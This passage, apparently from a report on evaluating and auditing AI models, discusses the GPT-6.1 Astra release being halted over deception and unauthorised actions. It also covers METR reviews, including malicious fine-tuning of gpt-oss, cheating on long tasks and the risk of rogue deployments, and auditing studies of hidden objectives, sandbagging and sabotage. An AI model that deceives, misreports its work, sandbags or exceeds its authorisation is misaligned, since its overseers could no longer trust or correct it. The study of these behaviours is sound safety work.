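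With 600 prompts, those percentages are unlikely to be due to chance. But both judges came from OpenAI and might make the same mistakes, and a forced choice between two answers doesn't show how many answers were wrong. The result is still a reason to doubt that training the model to answer sensitive questions also made its answers reliable. Perplexity's censorship test could not have shown whether they were reliable, because it measured only whether the model answered.

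Perplexity reported that R1 1776 performed "on par" with the original on reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives differences of a few tenths of a percent on three benchmarks and a slightly larger one on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where the score fell from 80.96 to 79.8 percent. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to about a third of a problem. Perplexity concluded that the modification had "no impact" on core reasoning but did not say how large a loss would have counted as an impact.

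An outside test at first seemed to contradict the company. In *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*, Hugging Face user sszymczyk tried both models on puzzles about family relationships.

| People in the puzzle | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| 16 | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 94.5% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 20.5% |

A Perplexity employee doubted that sszymczyk had run the benchmark correctly. sszymczyk replied with samples of the model's reasoning, which began normally and then lost its spaces, switched to capitals or misspelled words. The employee then found a fault in the system that served the model. On a working copy, R1 1776 scored 77.5 percent on the 64-person puzzles. Perplexity repaired the service within days, and when sszymczyk repeated the tests, the difference was gone.

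Perplexity's modification had probably not damaged this kind of reasoning, so the company's claim held up on a test it hadn't chosen. But people using the public service had been getting a much worse model than the one Perplexity had described. The discrepancy was accidental, unlike Meta's decision to enter a special variant of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. Short questions would not have exposed the fault, because the garbling grew worse as the reasoning went on. Only Perplexity could repair the service, but the problem was found by a customer who had spent about $38 on the model in a few days.

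Naseh and colleagues also state that R1 1776 retained the original model's reasoning performance, but they were describing Perplexity's evaluation and did not test reasoning themselves, so their statement is not further confirmation.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. The company had designed the model to do longer, more complex tasks with less human help than earlier models needed. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests.

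*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately describe what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

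Astra had improved in other ways. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions.

That improvement raises the possibility of a capability confound. Suppose the older model gets far enough to need permission in 40 percent of tasks and goes ahead without it in 10 percent of those, so it oversteps in 4 percent of all tasks. If the new model gets that far in 80 percent of tasks and is just as likely to go ahead without permission, it oversteps in 8 percent. The rate has doubled although the tendency to go ahead without permission hasn't changed. When deciding how to retrain the model, OpenAI would want to know whether that tendency had changed, but it would have good reason to delay the release either way, because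 users would face twice as many unauthorised actions.

Internal testing worked as it should in this case. The developer found a problem before the public encountered it and gave up a planned launch on the eve of its developer conference. The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to let deception and unreliability block a release, though the reports don't connect the two.

The news reports rely on the same Wall Street Journal story and give no rates, test sizes or thresholds, so outsiders can't check much of this. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. The test results alone may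 have been enough to stop the release, but without the figures outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision under less pressure.

OpenAI plans to continue training from the same base for later GPT-6 models. The reports of 29 September give no new release date.

### An audit function that reports to the board

The people who test a model often answer to the executives who want to release it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers using an internal audit team, as banks and listed companies already do. Such a team reports directly to the board on whether the organisation's risk management and controls work, and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information.

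Gomez and colleagues divide its possible work into levels:

- Model-level audits examine whether the tests of a model reflect its real behaviour and whether its safeguards work.
- System-level audits look at what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- Governance-level audits examine who can approve a release, who can override an objection and what reaches the board.

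Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Governance arrangements change less often, so an audit of them stays useful for longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year could miss three releases.

A governance audit might have caught the gap in the GPT-4o process without testing any model. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but an auditor who looked for a launch-blocking test for each principle would have found none for sycophancy. The auditor could also have asked what happens when expert testers and A/B results disagree. At Perplexity, a system-level audit could have checked whether staff compared the model that customers received with the one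 they had tested.

These would be unusual uses of the proposal, which is mainly about catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A company would have to tell its auditors to check for flattery and serving faults as well, and a small developer like the medical company may not be able to afford an audit team.

Internal auditors would still answer to the company, which pays them. They report to its board rather than to the public, and the board approves their plan and can also want a product launched. Gomez and colleagues consider hiring outside specialists under an internal head of audit, or outsourcing the whole function. This may ease concerns about independence but gives more people access to sensitive information. Even then, a hospital choosing a model would not see the findings unless the company released them. The outside experts who reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of its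 gpt-oss models at least did not work for the company.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero on involving internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so some of the seven may have internal auditors whom their policies don't mention.

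### Why the cases give no failure rate

Cases like the GPT-4o update can make internal testing seem to fail more often than it does, because people investigate an update when something goes wrong and seldom write about one that worked. Suppose developers release 1,000 updates and 20 turn out badly. If half of the bad updates and 1 percent of the good ones lead to published case reports, there will be about ten reports of each kind. About half of the reports will describe failures, although only 2 percent of the updates failed.

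According to OpenAI's second explanation, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. This doesn't establish a failure rate of one in five, because it isn't clear whether the five include the April update, and the others may have had serious faults that never caused a public scandal. R1 1776's serving fault might also have gone unnoticed for much longer if one customer hadn't tried difficult puzzles on the model.

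Successes are even harder to count, because there is usually no public record when a developer rejects a checkpoint that nobody outside the company has heard of. The shelving of Astra became news because OpenAI had planned a release and a newspaper reported the change. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of updates drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, with the test results for each. An internal auditor could compile this list from company records, but the company could still keep it private.

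## Case reports: outside reviews before release

Some developers let outsiders see part of their private evidence, either before a release or while a model is in use inside the company. Published reports of these reviews are scarce, and most of the work discussed here was done by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. METR's experience may not be typical, but it is unusually open in its reports about what it saw and what it had to leave out. Readers can therefore usually tell whether it found a new fact, corrected the developer's method or only confirmed a claim.

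### Modifying gpt-oss before others could

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download and fine-tune them, including for harmful purposes, and OpenAI can't withdraw them. Tests of the released version alone would miss this risk, so OpenAI made its own harmful modifications to the larger model and measured the results. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

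They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing unsafe requests. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity.

A tester can easily mistake a model's tendency to refuse for an inability to answer. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so a tester who attributed the score to a lack of knowledge would have badly underestimated the model. The version trained to comply refused almost nothing, and Wallace and colleagues say that this training can preserve ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA.

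On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The cybersecurity version scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

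OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models and concluded that releasing it would add little to what they could already do. It had fine-tuned only its own model for this comparison, so it probably underestimated what attackers could get from the others. That bias makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger, so it doesn't weaken OpenAI's conclusion. A bigger problem is that the result depends on which models are already available. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's tests and made its own release look less significant. If every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

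### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from applying the same method to an older model, and could question the researchers for an hour.

METR (2025) describes the review's scope as "intentionally narrow". Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, suggest further tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The time limit reasonably answers the objection that outside reviews delay releases, but it also meant that a reviewer who thought OpenAI needed a two-month experiment could not usefully recommend one.

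In the model card, OpenAI (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they considered urgent, and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. The table shows some of the recommendations. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly | Corrected faults that had overstated performance, reran all models and added a similar test with unpublished material |
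| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported refusals before and after fine-tuning |
| State what resources the attacker has | Added the assumptions to the paper |
| Give clear criteria for a High classification | Described a holistic process but published no thresholds |
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | Refused, because it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain |
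| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria | Refused, because the test covered something the others didn't |
| Test whether an open model could supply answers that closed models refuse to give | Refused, because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the result would reveal little |

The attention to ProtocolQA made sense because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a model's classification could depend heavily on it. But the test has only 108 questions. A model that scored 35 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 points either way, which includes the median expert's score of 42 percent.

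OpenAI's third refusal is less convincing than the other two. OpenAI may be right that the available tests could not answer the question, which is still open. But the reviewer was worried about real malicious requests, and closed models are much more likely to refuse those.

The published counts don't quite agree. METR made 17 of the recommendations and considered 6 of them urgent. Subtracting these from OpenAI's totals leaves the other reviewers with 5 recommendations but 6 urgent ones, which is possible only if the reviewers' lists overlapped. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference is probably because METR considers the request for clear criteria only partly addressed.

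That request exposed the largest gap in the review. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them or how it had registered them. It is as if the medical company said its model had stayed within a margin fixed before testing, but did not disclose the margin. METR could examine how OpenAI measured the model's abilities, but it couldn't check whether the results crossed the thresholds.

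METR's contribution was therefore mainly to correct a method. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model itself. Across four automated tests, the model performed about as well as o3, whereas OpenAI's tests had mostly placed it lower. OpenAI reports that the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth in SecureBio's wider assessment, which included people trying to get harmful help from it. Both results are consistent with a classification below High, but SecureBio's automated tests suggest a slightly smaller safety margin than OpenAI's tests did.

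The two reviews also illustrate different functions that the Frontier Model Forum assigns to outside reviewers. METR checked the developer's methods and reasoning. SecureBio tested the same claim with its own methods and contributed specialist knowledge.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review of its methods instead of an independent repetition because the experiments needed equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have. This is a good reason for OpenAI to do the fine-tuning, but not all the testing. Once OpenAI had paid for the fine-tuning, which was the expensive part, SecureBio could test the resulting model, and other evaluators could have done the same.

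### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three scores

In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, the estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A third treatment gave 71 hours. METR considers its test unreliable at the top of this range.

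Part of the reason for the enormous range is that METR has few very long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that it was building longer ones. For a strong model, METR has to extend a fitted curve beyond the tasks it has. The curve assumes that the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), fall by a fixed amount b each time the task length doubles. If a model has log-odds L on tasks of length t, then

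time horizon = t × 2^(L / b)

Suppose t is 8 hours and b is 0.6. These values are invented, but they show how sensitive the estimate becomes.

| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 101 hours |
| 95% | 240 hours |

The last 5 points of success add 139 hours. If the model cheated in even a small share of its attempts, how those attempts are scored could matter more than anything else in the test.

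An attempt that involves cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure seems right for a customer who wants the work done properly, but it could lead evaluators to underestimate a dangerous capability. Reporting the range together with the share of attempts that involved cheating would be most useful for both purposes.

The same problem can mislead a developer who compares an update with its reference model. Suppose the two are equally capable, but the update cheats more often, including on tasks it could have done honestly. The update may seem more capable if the tester counts cheating as success, and will seem less capable if the tester counts it as failure. The tester would need to compare the two models' rates of cheating before concluding that ability had changed.

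### What outsiders learn from documents and reasoning

METR usually needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Its website lists 15 evaluation reports. METR describes 12 of them as partnerships, including those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (dated 22 September 2026). The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

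An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies could discover that a medical model confuses angina with a pulled muscle, but couldn't tell whether the company had rejected a better checkpoint. Company documents can help with such questions, and can help an evaluator decide how much of an earlier assessment still applies to an update. METR had previously judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain catastrophic risks. When OpenAI updated its programming model in November 2025, METR concluded that the new version, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a low-risk incremental improvement. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It also found no changes critical to the risk in the model's design, training incentives or means of acting. METR could hardly have established that from replies alone, so its conclusion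 probably depended on information from OpenAI.

Access to documents lets outsiders examine the argument for a release as well as the model. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and an internal team's criticism of it. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though METR did not show that the risk was high. The claim that FORM-8B had preserved its general abilities had a similar gap in its evidence.

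Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer, provide another kind of evidence. OpenAI says it gave several organisations direct access to these traces, and that this let assessors identify cases of scheming or sandbagging they might otherwise have missed. A sandbagging model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If an updated model appears to have lost an ability, its traces may show whether it tried and failed or deliberately gave a poor answer. The traces are an incomplete record of what a model computes, so finding no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence than finding one.

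### The Frontier Risk Report: four companies at once

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

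METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not yet make such deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them, but expected this to change substantially within months.

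No single company could have made this assessment, because it would have needed access to its rivals' internal models. But the report doesn't clear any particular model for release. METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically, regardless of when they release models. This seems sensible for risks that arise inside a company before a release, but an update made the week after the assessment would get no separate check.

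METR discloses the compromises it made. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise without public notice. The four named companies stayed, but readers wouldn't know if a fifth had joined and left. Companies could also redact information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR says its need for good working relationships affected these decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

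These compromises make the report a poor guide to which company is safest, though they do not show that the main conclusion was wrong. If a company is not criticised in the report, that is not much evidence in its favour.

### Eleven weeks of access at Anthropic

For its next large exercise, METR studied one subject at one company in more depth. From mid-August to late October 2026, it examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research and development. Anthropic provided internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers.

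METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and thought that much of the acceleration came from the use of AI. METR warned that the result might not apply to messier work, which is harder to score, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

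The access also let METR compare what Anthropic knew with what it had told the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. According to NDTV, METR also found that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration. An outsider with only the public version could have questioned Anthropic's reasoning but would have struggled to discover the understatement.

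This was a new finding about the company and partly confirmed its claims. Other people can't check much of it because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them.

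Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if METR is right to worry about the speed of progress, publishing those details could make the problem worse.

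Still, evidence withheld from the public could be shown to more than one outside group. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A second group, working under the same confidentiality terms, could reach its own interpretation without revealing the details to competitors. It is unclear whether enough qualified groups exist, given how often METR appears in these cases.

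Time is also a constraint. An eleven-week investigation would take up 77 of the roughly 110 days between major models, so evaluators can't easily repeat one of this depth for every update. They could assess a company's methods in depth once or twice a year and run narrower tests on each new version.

### Who decides what readers see

The table compares four of these exercises. In each, the developer had some control over what outsiders could publish, but the amount varied considerably.

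| Exercise | What METR could examine | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | Draft paper, details of the training data, transcripts | Scope of the recommendations; approval of METR's text |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | The model and sensitive information about it | Approval of METR's text |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information from four companies | Redaction of non-public information and the option to leave silently, but no approval of the public report |
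| Acceleration at Anthropic, 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data, interviews | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |

Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and dangerous information and in correcting errors. OpenAI says it approves testers' publications to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. But the contract excerpts it has released define confidential information broadly. One covers unreleased models, their outputs and any work the tester produced with them. Another covers the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement itself. Under either, a tester who found a serious fault before release would need OpenAI's permission to publish it.

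In the gpt-oss review, for example, METR's discussion of the missing thresholds originally mentioned differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which it did. METR says its conclusions did not change. Even so, a reader might want an outside reviewer to report changes between draft and publication.

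A developer can prevent factual mistakes without having a veto. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication and made minor corrections after they commented. Draft review and a right to redact specific secrets together seem to cover most of what a developer can reasonably want to protect. This arrangement would work even better if evaluators always disclosed important redactions and companies could not withdraw unannounced.

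Security is a stronger reason to restrict access than to restrict publication. A model trained never to refuse could be dangerous if it leaked, and every outsider who can use it adds some risk. OpenAI provides access to such models only when the evaluation requires it, under stricter security controls. That rule is sensible for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, but security would be a poor reason for the medical company to withhold its rejected checkpoints, since a model that slightly understates the urgency of chest pain is unlikely to be useful to an attacker.

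### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Outside reviews vary so much that "independently assessed" has little fixed meaning. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information the company selects. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 require progressively deeper and more continuous checking, and a level 4 audit could withstand deliberate deception by the company.

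Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They think the two highest levels need further research. The gpt-oss review would probably not reach level 1 by itself, because METR examined one set of experiments rather than the whole system. The Anthropic exercise had some of the depth of level 2, but only on one subject.

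Developers generally present outside assessment as an addition to their own testing. OpenAI, for example, says that independent evaluations "supplement" those it carries out under its Preparedness Framework. The cases support this view, since OpenAI had the equipment to fine-tune gpt-oss at scale and its staff could change the experiments when reviewers found a weakness. But the developer can still reject advice, as OpenAI did with half of the recommendations, so readers need to know what it rejected and why.

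Outside reviewers embedded in a company have a better chance of finding problems that nobody has asked them about. METR tried this in a three-week pilot at Anthropic before the Frontier Risk Report. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) reports that David Rein, the METR researcher placed there, found weaknesses in the company's controls on its internal agents, although the models were still too poor at parts of the process to do meaningful damage.

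By early November 2026, METR had published studies based on deep access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither shows that the companies have kept their September commitments to embedded assessment. McCandlish says that METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic began well before the commitment and is separate from it.

The OpenAI exercise was a pilot of a form of deep access. According to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, a Russian account of a Reuters report, METR found weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes.

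Even a fully kept promise might not help someone choosing a modified model for ordinary work. METR currently proposes to study three subjects with developers: signs of misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating research. These are reasonable priorities for an organisation concerned with catastrophe, but a hospital couldn't use them to check whether a model still gets drug doses right after an update. The hospital would need evaluators with a different brief. Those evaluators could use much the same access, and would want the reference model, the rejected checkpoints and the item-by-item results.

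## Studies of auditors: access, payment and new data

The case reports describe what METR and others found under the terms they accepted, but not what they would have found with more access, or whether auditors paid by someone else would have reported different results. To learn that, researchers have to vary the terms, or plant a fault and see who finds it, as some have recently done with language models. Those experiments mostly leave out payment and new data, which older studies of factory pollution and hospital software cover.

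### Misses that two testers share

A small illustrative model explains why a second tester may add less than expected. Suppose the medical company's own tests miss 20 percent of the faults in its models and an outside tester misses 40 percent. If the misses are independent, 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 percent of faults, escape both. Now suppose the outsider reuses the company's patients' questions and scoring program, and so catches only a tenth of what the company missed. Then 0.20 × 0.90, or 18 percent, escape. In general,

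share escaping both = share the company misses × share of those the outsider also misses

This formula does not include the outside auditor's overall accuracy. An auditor who missed only 18 percent of all faults would still let all of those through if the company had missed them too. A less accurate auditor who asked questions the company had not asked could let fewer through. An outside auditor therefore needs a different method as well as a different employer.

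Real auditors seem to miss the same faults. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to examine records of research projects, some of which a human researcher had sabotaged. A single audit scored 21.9 percent on average for identifying the planted faults, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. Taking the better of two audits for each fault raised the score to 33.9 percent, but it would have been about 39 percent (1 − 0.781²) if auditors missed faults independently. Some faults were probably hard for everyone. The auditors also received the same kind of help, two AI-written audits of each record, which may have led them to similar conclusions.

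GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, fully identified two faults that no human had even partly identified, and the humans fully identified one that no AI auditor had. Thirteen of the 33 faults were not fully identified by anyone.

The study also suggests caution about audits that rely on a developer's records, because an auditor can have all the relevant records and still miss what is wrong with them. The auditors had the full research logs, could run experiments and had 90 minutes to work. They gave a randomly chosen sabotaged record a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one only 59 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. An expert had hidden these faults on purpose, so ordinary mistakes at the medical company might be easier to find. METR's reviews also lasted much longer than 90 minutes.

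### Three teams with the weights and one without

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on access, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, at the expense of users. They taught it 52 invented biases of these programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. Then they trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

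Four teams that did not know the aim investigated the model.

| Teams | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and a sample of its training data | All three found the hidden aim |
| One | Prompts and replies only | Failed, despite extensive efforts |

Marks described such exercises as taking human teams a few days, so the successful audits were not especially long.

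The result is consistent with access mattering, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team with the least access would have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The three successful teams also had two advantages over the fourth, the weights and the data, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, partly because people can't play the game again once they know the answer. An agent that could chat with the model, inspect its internal workings and search its training data found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Anthropic found that the tools for reading the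 model's internals and searching its training data were both key to success. It had developed the agents on the same game, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that access to the weights is enough. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was correct. The table shows some of the tools they added to ordinary chat.

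| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model prompts the target to write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that holds probing conversations with a model | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

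Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions. Other tools went unused, such as plain text continuation without a helper, which the investigator never tried in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

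These results conflict with the four-team game less than they seem to, because the successful human teams had training data and the investigator in AuditBench did not. Plain text continuation also requires more access than an ordinary chat window provides, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an auditor could reasonably ask for it before asking for the weights.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, a useful compromise for companies that fear theft. Outsiders can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights, so they have more than black-box access (seeing only replies) but less than white-box access (having everything). Tlaie and Farrell argue that outsiders need more than replies because a model may behave differently in settings that the testers never try. The paper relies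 on argument and other people's research, and does not compare auditors with different access.

In all these studies, the experimenters knew which behaviours had been planted, so they could mark each guess right or wrong. Real audits have no known answer, so when an auditor reports finding nothing, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. The investigators in AuditBench also knew that each model had a behaviour to look for, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

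Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. This is a good reason for caution about frontier models, but it matters less for the medical company, whose cautious model is itself a narrow fine-tune.

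### False alarms

An auditing experiment needs honest models as well as bad ones, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a bad one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game in which one team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, though two of these had odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, meant to arouse suspicion.

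A second team had 160 person-hours to sort the five models without training them, and it got one right. It flagged all three honest models, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try this on every test during the game. It also sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning more for removing underperformance than for detecting it. Their study covered ten models, including those in a practice round, and had one team of auditors, and they do not claim to have measured a detection rate.

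The medical company's auditors, like anyone testing a modified model, should be able to run the original model as well. The rules barred this team from working out which original models the five came from, because a comparison would have helped. A comparison would show that a score had fallen, but not whether the ability was gone or only hidden. Taylor and colleagues knew of no reliable way to confirm a genuine loss, so they required the honest models to stay within 5 points of their originals. They also warn that shallow unlearning can hide an ability by accident. A developer who unlearns hazardous chemistry should therefore try to train it back before announcing that it is gone.

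False alarms are a bigger problem when real faults are rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of research projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6 percent of the projects their auditors flagged would actually have been sabotaged. An audit team that can investigate only a few alarms would spend nearly all its time on sound projects.

Auditors do much better when a model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work openly, for instance by deleting data, and added two honest ones. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations, and Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, correctly classified all five models within two hours.

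Petri's summaries and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually correctly marked the conversations that revealed sabotage, but averaging over thousands of other conversations hid them. Bowman found most of them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. The test is direct evidence that an internal audit can catch a fault that is not concealed, although Anthropic planted the faults, supplied the auditor and published the result.

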